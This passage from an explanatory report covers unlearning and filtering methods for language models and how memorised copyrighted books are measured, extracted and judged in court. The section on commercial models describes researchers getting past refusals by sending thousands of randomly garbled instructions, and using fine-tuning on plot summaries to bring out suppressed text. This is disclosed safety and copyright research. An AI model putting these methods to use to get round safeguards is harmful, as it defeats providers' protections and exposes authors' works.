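| How biology was removed | Fine-tuning steps to recover it | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
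| Deleting the reserved weights | 350 | 92 million |

The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 per cent. Its main advantage is that it still works when some labels are wrong. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, intending to delete the Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights too.

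Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once with GRAM, which adds a removable module for each. Their 800-million-weight model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Because each module can be on or off, one training run produces 16 versions of the model. Unlike with adapters, turning on several modules together did not harm performance.

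GRAM was also tested with half the labels missing. Without its modules, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 per cent of its training. For filtering, the figure was 85 per cent. Much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is general skill at predicting English, so even the 60 per cent figure may overstate how much virology the model knew. With complete labels, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, and the gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subjects grew with model size.

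These tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do for a user. Nobody yet knows whether later training as a chat assistant would blur the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and may never do so.

With GRAM, too, the provider still has the knowledge if it keeps the modules for trusted customers. Only copies of the model without the modules lack it. This is enough for an open-weight release if the developer deletes the modules before publishing. It would not satisfy someone who objects to the company holding the information at all.

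Related work applies routing to other problems. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) groups training data by meaning and assigns the groups to separate blocks of weights, so that later unlearning does less damage elsewhere. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) confines unwanted behaviour instead of knowledge.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

All these methods except full retraining require a decision before training. A developer with a finished model can instead apply unlearning to it, then train a new model to imitate the resulting model's outputs. Developers already use this second step, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models.

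In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether training a model to perfectly imitate one that lacks certain knowledge would remove that knowledge. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A new, randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same English-only outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

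This is strong evidence that two models can give the same answers while holding different knowledge. It also suggests why distillation helps. The new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it can't learn knowledge that remains in the old weights but doesn't affect those outputs.

In practice no English-only model would exist, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress Korean and then distilled the result into new models. These resisted relearning much better than the suppressed models, and sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the unlearning was poor. In a similar test on arithmetic, the model could still do some multiplication and division after unlearning with RMU, and the model distilled from it was easier to retrain.

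To save computing, the researchers also tried damaging the old model instead of starting afresh:

damaged weights = (1 − *α*) × suppressed weights + *α* × *β* × random noise

Here *α* sets how much of the old model to erase and *β* sets the strength of the noise. With *α* at 0 the model is unchanged, and with both at 1 it starts again from random weights. The developer then repairs the damaged model by distillation. Damaging the model more made the removal more durable but required more repair. The strongest setting removed knowledge as durably as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

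The method worked less well on a commercial model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. In tests with the WMDP questions, it slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by 4.88 per cent on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as its original training. A company could afford to use more, especially if it planned to distil the model anyway.

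### Knowledge can return through the prompt

Shumailov and colleagues point out that a model can use knowledge it never learned if someone supplies it. They imagine a developer who removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model keeps the concepts of cats, stripes and size, which it needs to discuss other animals such as zebras. A user can explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers. This works even after exact unlearning, so they conclude that a provider would still need to filter prompts and replies.

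O'Brien and colleagues asked their filtered models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

However, someone who can supply the missing information already has it, so a model discloses nothing by repeating Susan's number to a user who typed it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that a person who can search the web for something gains little from having a model do it. This is convincing for a telephone number but less so for a technical subject, where the model might explain or combine documents that the user could find but not understand.

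Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the supplied material, which gives a monitoring system more to detect. This helps only on a hosted model. Removing Susan's number from the weights doesn't help her if an assistant finds it on a public page through web search and passes it on, so the provider also has to control what the search tool returns.

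### A model can infer what the filter removed

Removing every statement of a fact from the training data may leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with invented labels. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. No document identified City 50337 as Paris, and the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away so that a nearby city wouldn't reveal the answer.

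After about 5,000 examples for each place, the model could often identify the city or country the label stood for, or what people ate there. It did so without the distances in its prompt or any written reasoning. In other tasks, models inferred a coin's bias from individual tosses, or a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

The ability was unreliable, and the models failed to learn some of the functions. Thousands of clean measurements about one labelled city are also much better evidence than the scattered hints a filter would leave in ordinary text. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on a lot of general biology and still scored at chance when they could not compare the answers, so they apparently reconstructed little of what was missing. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both were given, and today's models are far more capable than either, so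 this reply may weaken as models improve.

A developer can also filter out the hints, if it can recognise them. There are hardly any for Susan's number, because a model can't work it out from her job, her friends or her address. Her address is easier to infer, since a model might work it out from a school, a bus route and a photograph of the street.

### Filters remove useful knowledge too

According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 per cent of the targeted documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. Filtering would also remove the other 56 per cent, which the developer had no reason to exclude. General tests may not reveal the loss if those documents concern a narrow field.

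Removing only the biology articles from the Wikipedia training data made the model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science. Removing articles on those subjects as well kept out more biology but further reduced the model's knowledge of them. Deleting the weights reserved for biology gave a better balance, leaving a model that knew less biology than either filtered model and more about the neighbouring subjects than the more strictly filtered one.

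Filtering individual tokens also limits the loss of other knowledge. "Virus" means different things in articles about influenza and computer security, and Rathi and Radford's classifier used the words on both sides to tell the meanings apart. Their models lost a little biology knowledge along with the medical knowledge but showed no loss in other subjects. With a less accurate classifier, a developer can filter more aggressively and rely on a larger model to recover useful knowledge from the remaining text, though this lowers performance somewhat in all subjects.

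Removing knowledge more precisely can't help where the wanted and unwanted abilities use the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems. An engineer who repairs a security flaw has to understand how an intruder would exploit it, so removing one ability would damage the other.

### Why a record is easier to remove than a skill

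A single text or record is usually easier to remove from the training data than a skill, because it has a clearer boundary. A developer can search for Susan's number and delete the pages that contain it. Little else in the training data implies the number, and the model loses almost nothing useful with it. A skill such as diagnosing illness draws on anatomy, statistics and ordinary reasoning, so a filter that removed all its sources would also remove much of what the model needs for other work.

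General tendencies may be even harder to keep out of the weights. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues contrast those attempts with their own results, and suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact.

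A few missed pages do matter less when the subject is broad. A model trained on 2 per cent of the medical literature will still be poor at medicine, but if the developer misses 2 per cent of the pages with Susan's number, the model may learn all ten digits.

Filtering also costs less per item when it removes a broad subject. Filtering out medicine takes one decision before one training run. Susan will probably ask after training has finished, and retraining the model for her costs as much as retraining it to remove medicine. A developer could instead strip anything that looks like a private telephone number from the data before training. That would protect Susan without her asking, though it would probably also remove the numbers of some plumbers and restaurants that want people to call.

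## How can one tell whether a model holds a copyrighted text?

A developer may know that a novel was in the training data but not whether the model can still recite it, and outsiders often know neither. The clearest evidence that a model holds a text is that it reproduces a long passage word for word when the passage isn't in the prompt and the model can't search the web, since the words must then have come from its weights. A test for this must allow for replies that vary between attempts and for chance matches.

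### How many attempts?

Researchers usually take 100 tokens of a training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. Most have checked only once, using the decoding rule that always picks the most likely token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can miss memorised text. In one example, the research model Pythia 12B matched the original for 36 tokens but then ranked the right token second, so the usual rule picked the wrong one and the rest of the continuation no longer matched. When the model instead drew each token at random from the 40 most likely, it had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing all 50 correctly.

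Their alternative, *probabilistic extraction*, measures the chance that one attempt yields the exact passage:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the right token, given all the tokens before it. Researchers can calculate *p* by running the passage through the model once, without generating any replies. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of getting the passage at least once is

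1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.01, someone needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, because 0.99⁶⁹ is just under one half. Repeated attempts are most useful to someone who can recognise success, such as a thief who can test whether a credit card number works.

A model that has not memorised a passage has almost no chance of producing it. Even if the model gave each correct token a probability of one half, which is generous for ordinary prose, its chance of getting 50 in a row would be about one in a quadrillion. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured this chance by testing Meta's Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Excluding copyright notices and popular quotations, the most likely of some 62,000 passages in one novel had a probability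 of about one in 10 quadrillion.

| Passage | Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 30B | 35.2% | 2 | 7 |
| The worked example | 1% | 69 | 299 |
| The lowest chance that Cooper and colleagues count as extraction | 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| The likeliest passage in the unseen novel | 0.00000000000001% | 7 quadrillion | 30 quadrillion |

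The threshold of 0.1 per cent will therefore exclude some memorised passages, but it is very unlikely to include one that the model produced by chance.

### Measuring a whole book

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers have used for training. The researchers drew half of the 200 at random and selected the rest themselves, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. They tested a 100-token passage from each book, moved ten characters along, and tested again until they reached the end. They then calculated what share of each book fell within at least one passage that the model could complete.

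The table compares two books in three models that all trained on Books3. Each column sets a minimum chance of success per attempt.

| Model | Book | Share extractable at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
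| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A model does not necessarily memorise a book it was trained on. Larger models and newer generations of Llama generally memorised more, but models of similar size also differed. Llama 3.1 70B could complete passages covering 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while comparable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba could complete about 4 and 6 per cent.

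Even Llama 3.1 70B could complete less than 2 per cent of most of the 200 books. It could complete about 0.6 per cent of random passages from the whole of Books3. That average is accurate but is a poor guide to any one book, since the same model holds essentially all of Orwell's *1984*, so an author has to test her own novel to find out whether the model holds it.

These figures describe short pieces, and a model that can complete every piece might still fail to reproduce the text continuously. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* in one run, which produced the near-exact copy mentioned earlier. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used a decoding procedure that follows several continuations at once and keeps the most likely. The model then continued from its own text. Their only other help was to insert the next chapter number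 whenever the model signalled that the text had ended. The result scored 0.992 against the real book, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

A separate team, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), got a similar result in *Memorization* with a book in the public domain. They used a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* very closely from its first 500 tokens. They too found that success varied widely between books.

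### When a test finds nothing

A failed test is much harder to interpret than a successful one. Given 50 tokens of preceding text at a time, Llama 3.1 70B could complete about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Given 800 tokens, it could complete nearly 80 per cent. Someone who ran only the shorter test would have concluded that the model held little more than a few famous passages.

Longer prompts don't make every text extractable, though. Given 800 tokens of the unseen novel, the model could still complete only the copyright notice. It also failed to reproduce some passages from books it had trained on at any prompt length tested, and the gains from longer prompts were levelling off. A score that stays low as the prompt gets longer is therefore fairly good evidence that the model doesn't hold the text.

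### Getting books out of commercial models

Companies train their commercial chat models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and may also filter the replies. To test whether this works, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, from four hosted models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 the first part of a book's opening passage and told each model to continue it word for word. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent each one many randomly garbled versions of the instruction until it complied.

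Their measure of success ignores short matches. It joins matching runs of words that are separated by only a few differences, discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words, and divides what is left by the length of the book. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| Model | Garbled versions needed | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
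|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model, so the table doesn't show which model memorised the most. Most other attempts recovered no more than 10 per cent of the book, though Claude also reproduced almost all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. None of the models could continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. They couldn't continue Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War* either, although it had been in Books3 for years.

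GPT-4.1's low score partly reflects its refusals. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more of several books when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and repeated requests it had refused. The 4 per cent is therefore a minimum for what the weights held.

GPT-4.1 also shows the difference between knowing a story and holding its text. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene with the right characters and events, in which a pale figure steps out of the trees and a young knight fights it. None of that text counted as extracted, because its wording differed from the book's.

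### Asking with a plot summary

To prompt a model with a book's opening, a person must already have at least part of the book. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues used plot summaries as prompts instead. They divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn such summaries back into the original text, then tested them on 81 books left out of the fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' own services, so they didn't need those models' weights.

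Each fine-tuned model wrote 100 versions of every excerpt. The researchers marked each run of at least five consecutive words that also appeared in the book, and removed phrases that the summary had supplied. A book's *coverage* is the share of its words that were marked in at least one version. Suppose a chapter has 1,000 words. One version reproduces a run of 40 words, and another reproduces a run of 30, of which 10 overlap with the first. A third reproduces six words that were in the summary, so they don't count. Coverage is then (40 + 30 − 10) ÷ 1,000, or 6 per cent.

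Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4 per cent, and it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Haruki Murakami's novels alone and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. Average coverage was 48.5 per cent, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words. Murakami's novels don't contain the text of *The Hunger Games* or *Coraline*, so the models must have held it already.

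Two further experiments on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* suggest why this works. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain and almost certainly in the original training data, brought out about as much of the book as fine-tuning on Murakami. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories, which were probably not in that data, added little coverage and almost no long runs, so learning to expand summaries was not enough by itself. Liu and colleagues think that training on familiar books reconnects a model with other text it has stored.

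The coverage figures make the copying look more extensive than it was. In the Murakami experiment, 77 per cent of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, which a model can sometimes match by chance. When the researchers compared the models' writing with unrelated books, coverage averaged 11 per cent. The true rate of chance matches may be higher, since a model writing about the right characters and events would match more of the book's phrases. Long runs are much stronger evidence, but only about 6 per cent of the covered words, or roughly 3 per cent of an average book, were in runs of 50 or more. For *Coraline*, though, the long runs GPT-4o produced made up 69 per cent of the book.

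The researchers also measured coverage before and after chat training, using Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has published at both stages. Before chat training, the model reached 92 per cent on one book. Chat training reduced coverage to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. As with the unlearned facts that returned after fine-tuning, chat training had mostly suppressed the text without removing it from the weights.

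### Is it only famous books?

Most of the striking results come from famous books. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's average coverage and its number of ratings on the website Goodreads. Ma and colleagues also found that popular books were easier to extract. *OWL* (2025) tested whether models could recognise passages or fill in missing names. Scores were high for *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* but near zero for less prominent works.

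The likely explanation is repetition, since popular books are copied and quoted many times online. Quotations alone can produce a match. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, and when Cooper and colleagues tested it on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could complete only four short passages, which contained widely copied quotations such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

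Quotations are a weaker explanation for runs of several hundred words. Liu and colleagues searched two huge collections of web text for the longest runs they had extracted. About 90 per cent of those over 150 words had no exact match, but only 13 per cent had no match once the search ignored capital letters and punctuation. The models therefore hold the text in their weights, but the search doesn't settle whether they learned it from complete books or from the web.

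The tested books were popular, which limits how far the results apply. The results show that some models hold some books nearly whole, but they provide no evidence that a model holds most of its training text. Before testing, the best guess is that a model can recite very little of an obscure novel.

### Does the tester supply the answer?

Another objection is that these methods give the model the text they are meant to find. Cooper and colleagues needed the whole book to test every passage of it, so their method is a poor way to pirate a book. But this doesn't weaken the evidence that the model holds the text, because the 50 tokens in the prompt don't contain the 50 that follow, and the models could not continue unseen books even from much longer prompts.

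The summaries that Liu and colleagues used also came from the books. They kept the characters' names and the order of events, and on average contained about a fifth of an excerpt's substantive words. But across more than 73,000 tests, the researchers found almost no relationship between how much a summary shared with the original and how long the resulting copies were. This suggests that the summaries were not the source of the copied text.

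### What the developers say

OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and Google said that the model itself contains no copy of the training data. In a more careful account, Hayes and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, write that models don't contain "bitwise or code-wise copies", but call a text memorised if the right instructions can make the model generate a very close copy.

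That wording is compatible with all the experiments. Nobody claims to have found a file of *1984* inside a model. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Mark Lemley, a law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI, said he wasn't sure whether a model contains a copy or a set of instructions for making one. The distinction may matter a great deal in court, but the model can produce the text either way.

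Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four models now have successors, which may have better safeguards.

Google has a filter for recited text. During the fine-tuning experiments, Gemini often returned an empty reply with a notice naming the book it was about to recite. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the system that runs the model, as well as in the weights. But the filter could use coded fingerprints of the text instead of full copies.

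### Would an ordinary user come across it?

The effort needed to extract a book affects how likely disclosure is, but not whether the weights hold the text, since no amount of effort could extract a book that the model had never learned. Few readers would send thousands of garbled requests or spend $120 to get a novel that costs much less in a shop, and Cooper and colleagues say that there are easier ways to pirate a book. But Gemini and Grok started reciting without any trick, and extracting three-quarters of *Harry Potter* from Gemini cost less than $3.

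These experiments can't show how often people receive copied text in normal use, because they were all designed to find it. The closest evidence is from GPT-4o before fine-tuning, which copied almost nothing when it answered thousands of requests for passages in a named author's style.

The risk is greater for people who use a writing assistant fine-tuned on novels. Liu and colleagues got the fine-tuned GPT-4o to copy runs of more than 20 words, and 40 per cent of these came from a different part of the book than the summary described. For Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries produced the same excerpt. A novelist who asked such an assistant for an original scene could therefore receive someone else's sentences and might not recognise them.

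## Is a text held in the weights an infringement if it is never output?

A firm that photocopies a novel without permission and locks the copy away can infringe copyright even if nobody ever reads it, because copyright gives authors separate rights over copying a work, distributing copies of it and making it available to the public. Some language models can reproduce whole novels from their weights. If those weights legally count as copies, an output filter stops the model's replies from infringing, but the provider still has an infringing copy.

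EU and American statutes define copying broadly. Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive covers temporary and permanent reproduction "by any means and in any form", in whole or in part. American law gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce a work in copies. Neither law requires anyone to read the copy. Lemley and Cooper cite an American appeals court that counted unused copies of a computer program when it calculated damages.

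Infringing a copyright is different from harming its owner. A novelist loses sales when readers get her book from a model instead of buying it, which is a disclosure harm. A copy that nobody can read costs her little, except perhaps the licence fee she could have charged for it. The right of reproduction still lets her object to the copy itself, but courts disagree about whether a model contains a copy.

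### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in reply to simple requests. The lyrics were by nine German authors, according to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026). OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training text, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users were responsible for the replies.

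The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. It found the matches between the song lyrics and ChatGPT's replies too long and complex to be coincidence, so it concluded that the models held the lyrics. The court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed in the weights only as probabilities, since a machine could turn them back into readable text. It held that the memorisation and the replies each infringed copyright, and that OpenAI was responsible for both. Filtering ChatGPT's output would therefore have dealt only with the replies. The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement and to disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and held it liable for damages. The ruling is under appeal.

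On 31 July 2026, the Munich court again agreed with GEMA that memorisation in a model counts as reproduction, this time in a case against Suno, whose model generates music.

Much of the argument in these cases concerns an exception in EU law for text and data mining. It lets people copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the rights holder has opted out. The directive defines mining as analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". According to Conventus Law, the Munich court in GEMA's litigation accepted that the exception covers copies needed for analysis, such as a text converted to another format, and that the statistical patterns a model learns are the kind of information mining is meant to produce. But the court thought memorisation went further, because the model had taken in the works themselves. The exception rests on the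 assumption that analysing a work leaves the author free to exploit it, and the court held that this assumption no longer applies once the weights contain the work.

Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the first Munich judgment as confirming that companies may train on copyrighted works under the exception, provided the training does not lead to memorisation. That condition is hard to meet because a developer cannot know before training which of millions of texts the model will memorise, and Lemley and Cooper doubt that anyone can eliminate memorisation entirely. A company could therefore start training lawfully and end up with an infringing model. Okoń concludes in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that treating memorisation as infringement effectively undermines the exception.

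Wyczik (2025) argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court mistook training for copying. EU law has a separate exception for including a work incidentally in other material, as when a poster appears in the background of a film. Memorization resembles this when a model has picked up a stray line of verse by accident, but less so when it outputs a complete lyric to anyone who asks.

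### Photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the High Court in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about copied outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, which gave Getty what it could have won on that claim. The remaining copyright claim was about the model itself.

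Getty relied on a rule against importing or distributing an "infringing copy". It argued that Stable Diffusion was one because making the model in the United Kingdom would have involved copying Getty's photographs. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an infringing copy, but held that it must contain a copy of the work or have contained one at some point. Getty had not claimed that the weights stored its photographs, and the judge found that they did not. Lemley and Cooper quote evidence from the judgment that a single training image has only a limited effect on the weights.

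Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, which succeeded because some early versions of the model had generated pictures with Getty's watermark. The watermark appeared on a vast number of training images, which fits the finding that models memorise material repeated in their training data. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The statutes explain less of the difference than they seem to. GEMA complained that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics and Getty that Stability had imported an infringing copy, but both claims depended on whether the weights contained the work. British law, like German law, treats storing a work electronically as copying it.

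The evidence explains much more of the difference between the two rulings. GEMA could show the court replies containing the lyrics, and the most likely source was the weights. Getty did not argue that the weights stored its pictures, so the judge had no reason to decide whether a memorised picture would count as a copy. Her finding also doesn't apply to every image generator. Lemley and Cooper cite earlier work in which researchers extracted training images from models of the same general type.

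The two courts would still disagree somewhat if they had the same evidence. The High Court described the weights as the product of patterns learned during training and contrasted this with storing a work. The Munich court treated a pattern precise enough to reproduce a lyric as a way of storing it. The Munich court's view fits the extraction experiments better, but the High Court's description is accurate for most training material, which models cannot recite.

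### An adviser to the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle some of this for EU countries, but its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, may not. In that case, a user asked Google's Gemini to summarise an article on a Hungarian website about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini's answer gave the dimensions of a pool that the article did not mention. The website's owner sued under a right that EU law gives press publishers, not under copyright in the article.

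Gemini can fetch pages from the web while it composes an answer, so it could have summarised the article without holding any of it in its weights. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar called the questions about training hypothetical and advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer them. According to the Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained on the articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers.

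Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses training for completeness and concludes that the exception for text and data mining generally permits it. He deals with "The trained model in itself" under a heading stating that using protected works for training "involves acts of reproduction", which suggests some sympathy with the idea that a model can be a reproduction. Such a reproduction would not necessarily be unlawful, since the next part of the opinion considers whether the exception covers the copies. He also warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule, so it gives little support to either side of the dispute over weights.

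His advice about outputs is firmer. Publishers have no monopoly on the facts they report, so a chatbot can repeat them. It may infringe if it gets round a paywall to reach the article, or if its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, so that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate, credible and effective measures against it. A working filter could therefore protect a provider against claims about outputs. Rijo reports that Szpunar thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe.

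### Fair use in the United States

American law has a broader defence, fair use, under which courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Suppressing output matters more under this test, because copying is easier to defend if it never shows readers the author's words.

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorised the plaintiffs' books almost word for word. But Anthropic had placed filters between the models and their users, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing copy had reached anyone. Alsup held that the training was fair use even on that assumption, but wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

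Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books and kept them as ordinary files in a permanent library. Alsup held that training on some of them did not excuse this, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. A company can therefore pay heavily for holding books it never shows anyone, even where a court finds that training on books is lawful.

In *Kadrey v Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that even prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training text could not extract more than about 50 words from any plaintiff's book. Nobody could read the books through Llama, so he rejected the argument that its outputs replaced them. He was more concerned that a model could flood the market with competing books without copying a sentence. That harm would come from using the model, and a filter for copied text would not prevent it. The plaintiffs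 offered too little evidence of this harm, and Meta won. Lemley and Cooper, one of whom has represented both Meta and Anthropic, argue that existing law doesn't count competition from non-infringing works against fair use.

These rulings concerned the copies that companies made for training. According to Lemley and Cooper, no US court has yet decided whether the weights are a copy. Courts have mostly rejected a cruder claim, that a model or its output must infringe simply because the company trained on the plaintiff's work. Chhabria had called one version of this claim "nonsensical" earlier in *Kadrey*, and a New York court dismissed another in May 2026. The US Copyright Office has stated that anything the weights contain is a fixed copy, but it cited no case for this.

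| Case | Evidence about the model | View of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | It recited lyrics in reply to simple requests | They contain infringing reproductions; under appeal |
| *GEMA v Suno*, Munich, July 2026 | The court found that it had memorised songs | Memorisation is reproduction |
| *Getty Images v Stability AI*, London, November 2025 | Getty did not claim that the weights stored its pictures | Not an infringing copy; appeal heard November 2026 |
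| *Bartz v Anthropic*, California, June 2025 | The judge assumed memorisation; no infringing outputs alleged | No separate ruling; training was fair use |
| *Kadrey v Meta*, California, June 2025 | No more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book extracted | No separate ruling; training was fair use |

### Does it matter how easily the text comes out?

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will find a copy in a model only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. The American copyright statute defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it for more than a brief period. Read literally, the definition also requires the author to have permitted the fixing, so no unauthorised copy could ever infringe. Courts have ignored this absurdity, but because of it Lemley and Cooper doubt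 that the wording alone can settle a hard case.

They look for guidance in older technologies. A compressed photograph loses some detail, but it still counts as at least a partial copy, and the same file produces the same picture every time. A word processor can produce any novel, but only if the user types the whole novel, so nobody would say it contains one. The computer game *No Man's Sky* generates planets partly at random as the player reaches them, so a court would probably say unvisited planets are not yet in the game.

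Llama 3.1 70B stores the first *Harry Potter* novel much as a compressed file would, because the same short prompt produces the book each time. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy. They think it contains no legally meaningful copy of *Sandman Slim*, because thousands of attempts to extract that book produce almost none of it.

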